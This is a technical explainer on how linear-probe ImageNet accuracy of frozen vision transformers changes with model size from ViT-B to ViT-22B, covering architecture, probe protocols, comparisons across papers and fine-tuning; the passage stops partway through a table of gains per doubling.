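# Linear-probe accuracy of vision transformers from 100 million to 22 billion parameters

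## Vision transformers, frozen features and the question of scale

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Researchers usually train a ViT once, at great expense, on a very large collection of images, and then reuse it for many tasks. The reusable part, which is everything except the final task-specific classifier, is called the backbone. Researchers can test how good a backbone is with little compute by freezing its weights and training a single linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output. They then measure the probe's accuracy on images it was not trained on.

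How much more accurate is a linear probe when the frozen vision transformer has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets)? Published models range from about 86 million to about 22 billion parameters, a factor of roughly 250, or more than two tenfold steps. At the top of that range, *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports 89.5% on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification. This result alone can't separate the effect of size from that of the training images, the resolution or the length of training. Isolating the effect of size requires comparisons within a size series, a set of models that share a recipe and data and differ mainly in parameter count.

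### From an image to a list of numbers

The basic design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, in which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried to apply a standard language transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The model divides a colour image 224 pixels on a side into 14 rows of 14 square patches, or 196 in total. Each patch is 16 pixels wide and contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector, called a token, whose fixed length d is the width of the model. Smaller patches produce more tokens, so the same image yields 256 tokens with patches 14 pixels wide.

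The sequence alone doesn't indicate where each patch was in the image, so the model adds a learned position vector to every token. It also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers that all have the same form. The number of layers is called the depth. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between patches by comparing every token with every other and adding to each one a weighted mix of the whole sequence, with the most weight on the tokens that match best. The feed-forward part then transforms each token separately with a small two-layer network, whose hidden width, m, is typically about four times d.

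The last layer's output at the position of the class token summarizes the whole image in 768 numbers for the smallest model considered here and 6,144 for the largest. When the backbone is frozen, these numbers are its frozen features. Some later models drop the class token and pool all the patch tokens instead. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) compared the options in *Scaling Vision Transformers* and found little difference in accuracy.

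Very little in this design is specific to images. Older convolutional networks have the adjacency of pixels built into every layer. A vision transformer starts with no information about which patches are adjacent and has to learn all spatial relations from data. This is one reason the effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of the training set.

### Counting parameters

Width, depth and hidden width fix the size of the model almost completely. The attention part of a layer uses three d-by-d matrices to compute its comparisons and mixtures, and a fourth to combine the results, which makes 4d² parameters. (Models split attention into several parallel "heads", but each head is proportionally narrower, so the total stays the same.) The feed-forward part needs one matrix from width d to width m and another back again, which makes 2dm. So:

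parameters ≈ depth × (4d² + 2dm)

For ViT-B, with d = 768, m = 3,072 and 12 layers, each layer has 2.36 million attention parameters and 4.72 million feed-forward parameters, which gives 84.9 million across all layers. The published figure is 86 million because it also includes the patch map, the position vectors and other small terms that the formula leaves out. For ViT-22B, with d = 6,144, m = 24,576 and 48 layers, the formula gives 21,743 million, which matches the published count to the nearest million.

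When m = 4d, the expression simplifies to 12 × depth × d². Doubling the depth then doubles the parameter count, and doubling the width quadruples it. ViT-22B is four times as deep as ViT-B and eight times as wide, so the formula makes it 4 × 64 = 256 times as large, or eight doublings.

The table gives the conventional size names. The shapes of B, L and H come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, those of g and G from Zhai and colleagues, and those of e and 22B from Djolonga and colleagues.

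| Name | Width (d) | Depth | Hidden width (m) | Formula, millions | Published, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 85 | 86 |
| L | 1,024 | 24 | 4,096 | 302 | 303–307 |
| H | 1,280 | 32 | 5,120 | 629 | 632 |
| g | 1,408 | 40 | 6,144 | 1,009 | 1,011 |
| G | 1,664 | 48 | 8,192 | 1,840 | 1,843 |
| e | 1,792 | 56 | 15,360 | 3,802 | 3,926 |
| 22B | 6,144 | 48 | 24,576 | 21,743 | 21,743 |

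The formula fits ViT-e worst, falling about 3% short. Two steps in the table, B to g and G to 22B, come close to the tenfold increase in the opening question, at a factor of about 12 each. B to g adds both depth and width, while G to 22B adds only width, since both models have 48 layers.

The number after the slash in a model name such as ViT-L/16 is the patch width in pixels. Patch width barely changes the parameter count, but it greatly affects the amount of computation, because smaller patches mean more tokens to process. Zhai and colleagues list B/32 at 87 million parameters and B/16 at 86 million, yet B/16 needs about four times as much arithmetic per image. A model can therefore have more parameters than another but need less computation.

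The letters are not standardized either. Google's ViT-g has a width of 1,408, while the ViT-g in Meta's DINOv2 family has a width of 1,536. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) relabels the DINOv2 shape ViT-1B, the smallest in a series that goes up to ViT-7B. Applying the formula to the paper's published shapes gives 1.13 billion parameters for the "1B" model and 6.4 billion for the "7B" model. These errors are small next to a tenfold difference in size, but the computed count is safer than the name for a careful plot.

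### Pretraining and testing

Pretraining is the long first stage that sets the backbone's weights. The model is then tested on a different and usually much smaller dataset. Djolonga and colleagues pretrained ViT-22B on about 4 billion images, going through them roughly three times, whereas the ImageNet training set for the probe has 1.28 million.

The two common ways to run the test are fine-tuning and linear probing. Fine-tuning continues to train the whole backbone on the new task, which changes the features, so the final score reflects both pretraining and adaptation. A linear probe keeps the backbone frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features. The blog post *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters* (Padlewski and Djolonga, 2023) says that a probe takes much less compute to train than full fine-tuning and is easier to set up. Probes are also useful for studying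 size because any gain from a larger model must already be in its features, in a form that a linear classifier can use.

Pretraining itself comes in three kinds:

- Label-supervised pretraining teaches the backbone to predict class labels, which for Google's largest models meant some 30,000 categories that a semi-automatic process had attached to the images.
- Self-supervised pretraining uses images alone and makes a task out of them, for example filling in hidden patches or giving matching outputs for two altered views of one photograph.
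- Image-text pretraining uses images with their captions, typically training an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its own caption end up close to each other in a shared space of vectors. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, is the best-known example.

Freezing a model's weights is also useful outside research. Meta's *Introducing DINOv3* describes a single self-supervised backbone that can be used for object detection, depth estimation and segmentation (assigning every pixel to an object or region) without fine-tuning.

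There is no reason to expect all three kinds of pretraining to benefit equally from larger models. They are hard to compare because they have usually differed in data as well as method. Fan and colleagues point out that self-supervised models typically learned from millions of images, or a few hundred million resembling ImageNet, while CLIP models learned from billions of image-text pairs from the web. If a large CLIP model beats a small self-supervised one, the difference could be due to size, captions or data, and the two scores alone are not enough to determine which.

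### ImageNet-1k, accuracy and error

Most of the published probe results use ImageNet-1k, the dataset behind an annual recognition contest that began in 2010. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, it has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 in each of 1,000 classes, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class. Some of the classes are hard to tell apart, since 120 are dog breeds. The contest also had 100,000 test images with secret labels, but researchers commonly report accuracy on the validation images instead, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* already did in 2014 for most of its experiments.

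The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's single best guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy, the contest's main measure, counts an answer as right if the label is among the model's five best guesses. Random guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%. One percentage point is 500 validation images. With a different sample of 50,000 similar images, a score near 90% would change by up to about a quarter of a point by chance. Much of this variation is common to models tested on the same images, so the gap between two models' scores is more reliable than either score.

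When accuracy is already high, gains in percentage points understate progress. If every tenfold increase in model size halves the number of mistakes, starting from 40% error, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and then 95%. The gains shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5, so a reader who looks only at accuracy will wrongly conclude that scaling is becoming less effective. Similarly, a move from 60% to 62% looks twice as big as a move from 89% to 90%, but the first removes 5% of the errors and the second 9%.

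ViT-22B's accuracy of 89.5% is better read as an error rate of 10.5%, or about 5,250 wrong answers out of 50,000. Zhai and colleagues also plot error, on logarithmic axes, where a constant proportional fall appears as a straight line.

This error may never reach zero, because ImageNet gives each image one label and many photographs show several things. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five wrong labels, but the annotators only had to confirm that the named object was in the picture, not that it was the only sensible answer. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor can correctly be labelled "keyboard", and a model that answers "monitor" is then marked wrong. If such cases made 8 points of error unavoidable, for example, a fall from 11% to 10% would remove a third of the avoidable error. Judging whether larger models have stopped improving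 therefore depends a good deal on how much error is unavoidable, which can't be worked out from accuracy figures alone.

### Why forecasters watch this trend

Much AI forecasting assumes that performance improves predictably with scale. In its overview *AI scaling*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, presents scale as the main explanation for the field's progress and examines whether scaling can continue to the end of the decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that a tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount, and includes image recognition among its examples. It adds that these "scaling laws" have informed major investment decisions, but that they are empirical patterns which may break down outside the range observed so far.

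Most of the evidence on scaling laws comes from text. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of this research, found that language generation was the most common task for deriving them. Transformers that generate text were the most studied architecture, followed by vision transformers. Vision is thus one of the few fields outside language where researchers can test, over a wide range of sizes, whether larger models keep performing better. It was not obvious in advance that they would. Zhai and colleagues, who studied the question in 2021, pointed out that the most successful pretraining in vision relied on labels, unlike in language.

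A linear probe on frozen features measures transfer, which users of a pretrained model depend on. In *Scaling laws literature review*, written for Epoch AI, Villalobos (2023) concluded that performance on the training task improves predictably with scale across many architectures, but that no simple universal law covers transfer from one task to another. Progress on the first task predicts progress on the second fairly well when the two are similar, but details of the architecture and training settings start to matter when they differ.

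Vision backbones have stayed much smaller than language models. In 2023 the largest dense vision transformer before ViT-22B had 4 billion parameters, against 540 billion for the largest dense language model. The gap remains in 2026. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists the image encoders in four current families of vision-language models. Nearly all have 300 to 400 million parameters, about the size of ViT-L, and the one exception has 6 billion. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connects a 400-million-parameter encoder to a language model of 743 billion, more than 1,800 times its size. Developers may have settled on small encoders because larger ones add too little, or because larger ones cost more to run on every image. Their choice of encoder doesn't show which explanation is right, but probe accuracy across a range of model sizes is direct evidence about the first.

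## How a linear probe produces an accuracy figure

Probe accuracies show the effect of model size only if every model was tested the same way. Published probes differ in which backbone features they use, in image resolution and in how researchers train the classifier. These choices can change accuracy by more than a percentage point, while neighbouring models in a size series often differ by less than half a point.

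### Fitting the classifier

Researchers first run each labelled training image through the frozen backbone. A ViT-B/16 turns a 224-pixel image into 197 output vectors, one for each patch and one for the class token, but a linear probe needs a single vector per image. Researchers can use the class token's output, average the patch outputs, or join the class token's output to that average, which doubles the length of the vector.

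Whether the class token or the patch average works better depends on the pretraining. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) probed a range of self-supervised models with both. DINO trains the class token to give matching outputs for different views of an image. A ViT-B pretrained this way scored 77.5% on ImageNet with the class token and 71.4% with the patch average. MAE (masked autoencoder) hides about three quarters of the patches and trains the model to fill in the missing pixels. A ViT-B pretrained this way scored 67.2% with the class token and 66.1% with the patch average.

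The next step is to normalise the vector, because in some very large models a few features take values far larger than all the others. For patch averages, Lowe and colleagues use batch normalisation, which gives each feature the same mean and spread across images. For the class token, they use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers within each image's vector. Batch normalisation doesn't make the probe more powerful, because after training it is a fixed rescaling that the classifier's own weights could apply.

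The classifier is a matrix W with one row of weights per class, plus a constant b for each class. For an image with feature vector z, the score of class k is

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

where w_k is row k of W. The softmax function turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_1000)]

Training looks for the W and b with the lowest cross-entropy loss. This is the average, over the N training images, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class:

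loss(W, b) = −(1/N) × Σ log p_correct

With only three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. If the first class is correct, the image adds 0.17 to the sum. If the third is correct, it adds 3.17. Confident mistakes add the most to the sum and have the largest effect on the weights at each training step.

This loss is convex, which means that any local minimum is also the lowest point overall. Minimising it fully on the same features therefore gives the same loss from any starting point, which isn't true of fine-tuning. In practice most researchers stop after a fixed number of passes through the data, called epochs, so the result depends on settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Lowe and colleagues try five values of each, 25 combinations in all, and report the best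 result.

In the test, the probe picks the highest-scoring class for each validation image. Lowe and colleagues also use these images to pick the best of their 25 combinations of settings, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to select settings too. This makes the scores too high, but probably only slightly, because probes trained on the same features get mostly the same images wrong.

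### Does a wider feature vector help by itself?

For a feature vector of length D, the probe's weight matrix W has 1,000 × D weights. That is 0.8 million for ViT-B, whose width is 768, and 4.1 million for the largest DINOv3 and Web-DINO models, which have about 7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. (Web-DINO is the self-supervised series that Fan and colleagues trained on web images.) For ViT-22B, whose width is 6,144, it is 6.1 million. A larger backbone therefore usually has a larger probe, and some of the apparent gain from size could come from the probe.

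In the label-supervised series of Djolonga and colleagues, having more features seems to add little accuracy by itself, at least among the largest models. ViT-22B has 3.4 times as many features as ViT-e, but its probe accuracy is only 0.25 points higher, at 89.51% against 89.26%. The previous step, from ViT-G to ViT-e, added slightly more, 0.28 points, with only 8% more features.

Djolonga and colleagues also controlled directly for decoder size, though for depth estimation, which means predicting how far away each point in a photograph is. They reduced ViT-22B's 6,144 features to 1,792, the number in ViT-e, before the linear decoder, and the relative error stayed at about 0.165. When they enlarged the smaller models' decoders to match ViT-22B's, the error was still 0.208 for ViT-e and 0.222 for ViT-L. So ViT-22B's advantage on this task came from better features, not a bigger decoder.

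The squeezing control would not be informative on ImageNet, however. A classifier with 1,000 classes uses only 1,000 directions in the feature space, so a trained projection to 1,792 dimensions wouldn't restrict it. A proper control would have to select the smaller set of features without using the labels.

Greater width can also reduce accuracy, most clearly in few-shot linear probes, which are trained on a handful of labelled images per class. These are often trained by regularised least squares, which has an exact formula and needs no training loop. With one image per class, ImageNet provides 1,000 training images, while ViT-22B produces 6,144 features for each image. When there are at least as many features as images, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including wrong ones. The training images then don't determine a unique W, and the choice among many perfect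 fits depends on the regularisation.

Djolonga and colleagues ran few-shot probes on 25 tasks with 1, 5, 10 and 25 images per class. Larger models did better on many tasks, but on some they did no better. The researchers suggest that the wider features of ViT-22B may need more regularisation to prevent overfitting, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, a flat few-shot curve is weak evidence that the features have stopped improving.

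### How the main protocols differ

For the ViT-22B series, Djolonga and colleagues tried several ways of training a probe before choosing stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of images. They trained the probe for 10 epochs at 224 pixels, with mild random cropping and horizontal flips and no other regularisation. When they repeated some of the runs, the results were almost identical, so randomness in training the probe has little effect on the accuracy figure.

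"Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters" also reports results for L-BFGS, an optimiser with strict convergence guarantees on convex problems. This variant computed the features once, from images resized without random crops, and used 20,000 held-out training images to choose the strength of the penalty. L-BFGS never beat SGD, and on ViT-G it reached 88.79%, against 88.98% for SGD. L-BFGS is the more exact method, but the lowest loss on the training images needn't give the highest accuracy on new ones, and the random crops gave SGD a more varied training set. The gap of 0.19 points is nearly as large as the gain from ViT-e to ViT-22B.

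The features in this series come from an attention layer that pools all the patch tokens into one vector. Google trained that layer on labels during pretraining, which gives the linear probe an advantage because the frozen backbone already contains a component trained to summarise images for a classifier.

Fan and colleagues follow the evaluation procedure of DINOv2, Meta's earlier self-supervised family, and test each model on ImageNet at its pretraining resolution. Siméoni and colleagues use the class token alone and resize the images so that every self-supervised or image-text model receives 1,024 patches (448 pixels for models with 14-pixel patches and 512 pixels for models with 16-pixel patches). ViT-22B, at 224 pixels, received 256 patches. Siméoni and colleagues list Google's scores for reference but warn that the protocol was different and the numbers are not directly comparable.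 The 1.1-point gap between DINOv3 (88.4%) and ViT-22B (89.5%) therefore can't be attributed to the backbones alone.

### One model, two scores

DINOv2's largest model, a ViT-g with 1.1 billion parameters, appears in both Meta papers with different scores. So does the largest Web-DINO model.

| Model | Fan and colleagues | Siméoni and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-g | 86.0 (listed at 518 pixels) | 87.3 (448 pixels, with registers) | +1.3 |
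| Web-DINO 7B | 86.5 (224 pixels) | 85.9 (448 pixels) | −0.6 |
| Lead of Web-DINO | +0.5 | −1.4 | −1.9 |

The two papers differ on which model is better. In the first, the 7-billion-parameter model scores half a point higher, as one would expect if size helps. In the second, it scores 1.4 points lower than a model with a sixth of its parameters.

DINOv2's higher score came with the smaller images, so larger images don't explain it. But the checkpoints differed. Siméoni and colleagues tested the version with registers, a few extra learned tokens the model can use as working space, while Fan and colleagues list plain DINOv2.

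Image size doesn't seem to explain the Web-DINO gap either. Fan and colleagues trained their 7B model further on larger images, and it scored 86.3% at 378 pixels and 86.4% at 518. The amount of pretraining could matter more. Their 86.5% comes from a model that had processed 8 billion images, while an earlier version that had processed 2 billion scored 86.0%, only 0.1 points above the figure in the other paper. Any difference not due to the checkpoints must come from the probe's choice of token or its training settings.

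These discrepancies are large compared with the effect of size. Going from 1 to 7 billion parameters within the Web-DINO series adds 1.3 points in total, in steps of 0.2 to 0.5, and the two scores for DINOv2 differ by the same amount. Comparing DINOv2's 86.0% from the first paper with the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3's 88.4% from the second suggests a gain of 2.4 points for six times the parameters. Within the second paper alone, the gain is 1.1 points, and even that includes the effects of changes in data and training method. A size trend should therefore use scores from a single paper wherever possible.

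### Attentive probes and masked-image models

An attentive probe uses a small trainable attention layer instead of the class token or patch average. The layer compares a learned query vector with every output token, gives each token a weight, and passes the weighted sum to a linear classifier. Lowe and colleagues tested two versions, and the stronger one has a small feed-forward network between the attention layer and the classifier.

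An attentive probe keeps the backbone frozen, but it is not linear and is much larger than a linear probe. An attention layer and feed-forward network of the standard shape have about 12 × D² weights, where D is the model's width. That is 7 million at a width of 768 and about 200 million at 4,096, compared with 0.8 and 4.1 million for a linear probe. Because an attentive probe grows with the square of the width, the concern about large models getting large probes is greater here.

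Lowe and colleagues compare the probe types at 224 pixels after 20 epochs of training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for some of their models, with the stronger attentive probe in the last column.

| Backbone | Patch average | Class token | Attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 66.1 | 67.2 | 76.0 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 73.0 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-L | 70.5 | 72.7 | 80.0 |
| iBOT, ViT-L | 76.3 | 80.3 | 79.2 |
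| DINOv2, ViT-B | 82.2 | 83.7 | 84.2 |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | 84.1 | 85.4 | 85.9 |

MAE and data2vec 2.0 learn by filling in hidden parts of a single image, though data2vec 2.0 predicts a teacher network's internal features instead of pixels. They gain 4 to 9 points from the attentive probe. DINOv2 gains half a point, while iBOT, which combines masking with matching different views of an image, loses about a point. A more flexible probe fits the training images better but can do worse on new ones.

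The masked models gain the most from an attentive probe because their pretraining does not directly train them to gather information into one vector for the whole image. MAE is trained to predict missing patches from visible ones, which encourages it to store useful information at each position, and its class token receives no training signal of its own. If the information about a dog lies mainly in the 30 patches that show the dog, averaging over all 196 patches dilutes it, while an attention layer can learn to weight those 30 heavily. DINO-style training optimizes a summary of the whole image from the start, so an attentive probe adds little.

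The type of probe can therefore change the measured effect of size. From ViT-B to ViT-L, MAE improves by 8.3 points with the better linear probe but by only 3.5 with the attentive one, while DINOv2 improves by 1.7 points with either. Much of the larger MAE model's gain on the linear probe seems to come from better arranging information that an attention layer could already extract from the smaller model.

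The type of probe can also change how models rank. The iBOT ViT-L leads data2vec 2.0 by 7.6 points on linear probes but trails it by 0.8 points on attentive probes. Siméoni and colleagues saw a milder effect in video classification with a four-layer attentive probe. They note that training several transformer layers on top of the backbones partly evens out the differences between them.

### What a linear probe isolates and what it misses

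One argument for linear probes is that they take little compute. Ten epochs on ImageNet means running about 13 million images through the backbone. Pretraining ViT-22B meant processing about 900 times as many and also updating the weights. If researchers skip random cropping, they can compute the features once and store them, which takes about 16 gigabytes for ViT-22B at two bytes per number. Djolonga and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, by contrast, often needs the same level of resources as training the model itself.

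Saving compute is a good reason to freeze the backbone, but a weaker reason to insist on a linear classifier. Lowe and colleagues trained all their linear and attentive probes together, with 25 settings for each type, on a single shared pass through the backbone. The whole sweep took 7 to 9 hours on one or two GPUs, while pretraining one of their ViT-L models took 334 GPU-hours on a faster type of GPU. But attentive probes need every token's output rather than one vector per image, so storing their features takes a few hundred times as much space.

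The better argument is that any gain in accuracy must come from the features, since a linear probe can't build a detector for dogs out of detectors for edges. That holds only if everything else stays fixed, including several arbitrary choices. For the DINO ViT-B, the choice of token alone changed accuracy by 6 points. Such differences are a serious problem for comparisons across papers, but they matter much less within a size series, where the same choices apply to every model.

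Critics of linear probes also object that they miss information that is present but not in linear form. Segmentation is an example. Djolonga and colleagues tested ViT-22B on ADE20K, a standard segmentation dataset with 150 categories, and scored it by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. With a linear decoder, the model scored 34.6 with a frozen backbone and 54.9 with a fine-tuned one. With UperNet, a much larger decoder of about 783 million parameters, the scores were 52.7 and 55.3. Most of what the linear decoder missed must therefore have been recoverable from the frozen features.

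The final layer may also have discarded or buried information that earlier layers held. Djolonga and colleagues tested this on VTAB-1k, a set of 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each. On the eight "structured" tasks, such as counting objects or judging an object's orientation, a linear probe on ViT-22B's final features averaged 35.7%, while fine-tuning reached 61.8%. A linear classifier with access to the outputs of all 48 layers (349,081 features) reached 48.2%. ViT-22B learned from labels that name what is in a picture, so it isn't surprising that its final features work poorly for counting. On specialised images, such as medical scans and satellite photographs, the ordinary probe and fine-tuning both reached 87.1%.

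Defenders of linear probes can reply that a stronger probe does some of the processing itself, as well as uncovering information already in the features. Raw pixels contain all the information in an image, and a powerful enough "probe" on raw pixels is just another vision model. UperNet, with more parameters than a ViT-H, is already partway to being one. A backbone is also more useful when its information is easy to use, and producing information in that form takes real effort. When Lowe and colleagues changed the training target of a small MAE model from pixels to a teacher's internal features, its accuracy rose by 11.2 points on the patch-average probe and by 6.1 on the attentive probe. The attentive gain suggests that the model learned something from the new target, and the extra linear gain suggests that its features also became easier to use.

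A linear-probe score is best read as a measure of the information a linear classifier can use, which may be much less than the total information in the features. On ImageNet, this gap matters little for label-supervised models and models like DINOv2. For masked models, it is hard to interpret how linear-probe accuracy changes with model size without attentive-probe scores as well.

### Probing compared with fine-tuning

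ViT-G scores 88.98% on ImageNet with a linear probe at 224 pixels and 90.45% after fine-tuning at higher resolution, which is about 13% fewer errors. This gain of 1.5 points is larger than the gain from probing ViT-22B instead of ViT-g, which has about a twentieth as many parameters.

Djolonga and colleagues report fine-tuned scores for most of the label-supervised series. They re-scored ViT-G with a different crop of the test images, so its score in this table is 90.33%.

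| Model | Linear probe, 224 pixels | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuning resolution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 84.20 | 87.02 | 384 | 2.82 |
| L/16 | 86.66 | 88.60 | 384 | 1.94 |
| g/14 | 88.51 | 90.25 | 518 | 1.74 |
| G/14 | 88.98 | 90.33 | 518 | 1.35 |
| e/14 | 89.26 | 90.70 | 560 | 1.44 |
| 22B | 89.51 | 90.62 | 560 | 1.11 |

The fine-tuned models also used larger images, so each gain combines two effects. For ViT-22B, resolution seems to contribute less than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gives 90.44% at 384 pixels and 90.60% at 560 pixels (90.62% with averaged weights, as in the table), so most of the improvement is already present at 384 pixels. The two effects can't be separated completely without a fine-tuned score at 224 pixels.

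Djolonga and colleagues argue that probing a very large model can match or beat full fine-tuning of a smaller one, and can often be cheaper or easier. In the table, the probed ViT-22B beats the fine-tuned ViT-L by 0.9 points, which supports the first claim. But probing saves computation only in training. Even at its lower resolution, ViT-22B needs roughly 30 times as much arithmetic per image, so anyone classifying many images would soon use more computation than they had saved.

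Fine-tuning helps small models more than large ones, so model size affects fine-tuned accuracy less than probe accuracy. Between ViT-g and ViT-22B, probe accuracy rises by 1.0 point and fine-tuned accuracy by less than 0.4. After fine-tuning, ViT-22B is even slightly less accurate than ViT-e. Fine-tuning may let a smaller model make up for features it didn't acquire in pretraining, or the fine-tuned models may have less room to improve because they are closer to the error floor set by ambiguous labels. In either case, developers who can fine-tune on ImageNet-like data have less to gain from a very large backbone than the probe scores suggest.

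## Models trained on labelled images, up to 22 billion parameters

The longest series of linear-probe results for vision transformers comes from Google, which trained models of six sizes, from 86 million to 22 billion parameters, on images with class labels. Google published most of the series in 2021, ViT-e in 2022 and ViT-22B in 2023. No larger label-trained backbone seems to have appeared since. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares current backbones, and the only supervised ones it lists are Google's ViT-G, ViT-e and ViT-22B.

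### The 2021 scaling study

Zhai and colleagues studied whether the scaling patterns of language models also held in vision. They trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. The run that used the least compute took less than a day on one core of a TPU, Google's own AI chip, and the one that used the most took more than 10,000 core-days. The largest dataset, JFT-3B, is a private Google collection of nearly 3 billion images with noisy labels. The researchers removed 927,000 images that were near-duplicates of images in their test datasets, so that models couldn't score well by memorising them.

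They also varied the length of training, using a learning rate that fell slowly for most of a run and dropped to zero only in a short final phase. They could start this final phase from several points in one long run, producing a finished model each time. This reduced the compute needed to test many combinations of model size, dataset size and training length.

The main test on frozen features was a few-shot linear probe with ten labelled images per class, or 10,000 in total. ViT-G, the largest model, reached 84.86% on ImageNet, more than 5 points above the previous best vision transformer. Training a probe on the full ImageNet training set, which is 128 times larger, raises the same model's accuracy by only 4.1 points.

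Some of this success came from a training setting rather than size. Zhai and colleagues made weight decay 100 times stronger on the final classification layer than on the rest of the network. This made the models worse at the pretraining task but much better in few-shot probes. They suspect that the stronger decay pushes the classes further apart in feature space, but say they have no complete explanation. Google used the same setting for ViT-22B, so the series reflects training tuned for linear probes, and accuracy may scale differently with other training methods.

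The table shows ten-shot accuracy for models trained on JFT-3B. All of them processed 16.4 billion images, counting repeats, except ViT-G, which processed 20.5 billion. "Points per doubling" is the gain over the previous row divided by the number of times the parameter count doubled.

| Model | Parameters, millions | Ten-shot accuracy | Points per doubling | Errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
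| Ti/16 | 5.5 | 52.1 | – | – |
| S/16 | 22 | 67.6 | 7.8 | 18% |
| B/16 | 86 | 76.8 | 4.7 | 16% |
| L/16 | 303 | 81.5 | 2.6 | 12% |
| g/14 | 1,011 | 84.3 | 1.6 | 9% |
| G/14 | 1,843 | 84.9 | 0.7 | 4% |

Larger models were already bringing smaller gains in 2021, whether measured in accuracy points or errors. Zhai and colleagues noticed that their largest models were starting to fall behind the trend and concluded that even an infinitely large model would make some errors on ImageNet.

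The study also found that small models can't make use of very large datasets. With equally long training, Ti/16 scored 51.6% when it learned from 30 million images and 52.1% when it learned from 3 billion. For L/16, the same change raised accuracy from 67.2% to 81.5%. Larger models also learned more from each image. Ti/16 had to process nearly 100 times as many images to match an accuracy that L/16 reached early in training.

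### Why training failed at about 8 billion parameters

The next larger model was ViT-e, with 3.9 billion parameters. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built it in *PaLI* as the vision part of a model that answers questions about images. They wanted a larger vision model because the available language models were much larger than any vision model. They copied ViT-G's recipe almost exactly and found ViT-e only marginally better than ViT-G on ImageNet.

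The recipe stopped working at about 8 billion parameters. The training loss fell normally at first, then began to climb steadily within 2,000 steps. Djolonga and colleagues traced the problem to the attention layers. An attention layer scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from the first and a "key" vector from the second. A softmax turns these scores, called attention logits, into the weights that one token gives to others.

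In the 8-billion-parameter model, the logits grew to more than 50,000. A softmax depends on the differences between logits, and a difference of 10 gives one token about 22,000 times the weight of another. With logits in the tens of thousands, each token put nearly all its weight on a single other token, and training became unstable.

The cure was to apply layer normalisation (LN) to the queries and keys before multiplying them:

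attention weights = softmax[ LN(query) · LN(key) / √h ]

Here h is the number of components in each query and key vector in one attention head. Apart from a learned scaling factor, normalisation gives every vector a length of √h. The dot product of two such vectors can't exceed h, and attention divides it by √h, so the logit can't exceed √h. ViT-22B divides its width of 6,144 among 48 heads, so h is 128 and the limit is about 11. With this change, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without diverging.

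Earlier researchers kept large models stable by lowering the learning rate, from 0.001 for smaller models to 0.0004 for ViT-H. Normalising queries and keys makes this unnecessary. Djolonga and colleagues compared the two approaches on models up to ViT-L and found that the advantage of normalisation grew with model size, probably because it allows the higher learning rate. ViT-22B was therefore trained with a better method than the smaller models in its series, which may explain some of its lead.

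Two other changes saved time. In a standard transformer layer, the feed-forward part has to wait for the output of the attention part. In ViT-22B both parts work on the same input x, and the layer adds their outputs:

output = x + Attention(LN(x)) + FeedForward(LN(x))

The chips can then merge several matrix multiplications into one. The same design had sped up the training of PaLM, a Google language model, by 15% without making the model worse. Djolonga and colleagues also dropped some constant terms (biases), which increased chip utilization by 3%.

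ViT-G fit on a single TPU core, but ViT-22B did not, so Google split it across chips that exchanged data while computing. Training used 54.9% of the chips' theoretical peak, compared with 44.0% for ViT-e.

ViT-22B trained on 1,024 TPU chips for 177,000 steps of about 65,000 images each. That is 11.6 billion images, or roughly three passes through a version of JFT that had grown to about 4 billion images. At the reported speed of 1,150 patches per second per core, and assuming one core per chip, the run would have taken about 29 days.

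### Gains per doubling on ImageNet

Djolonga and colleagues probed all six sizes on the full ImageNet training set at 224 pixels. Accuracy rose by 2.46 points from B/16 to L/16, from 84.20% to 86.66%. The parameter count grew from 86 to 303 million, which is log₂(303/86) = 1.82 doublings, so accuracy rose by 2.46 / 1.82 = 1.35 points per doubling. The error rate fell from 15.80% to 13.34%, a relative reduction of 2.46 / 15.80 = 15.6%, or 1 − (13.34 / 15.80)^(1/1.82) = 8.9% per doubling.

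| Step | Accuracy | Doublings | Points per doubling | Errors removed | Errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 to L/16 | 84.20 → 86.66 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 15.6% | 8.9% |
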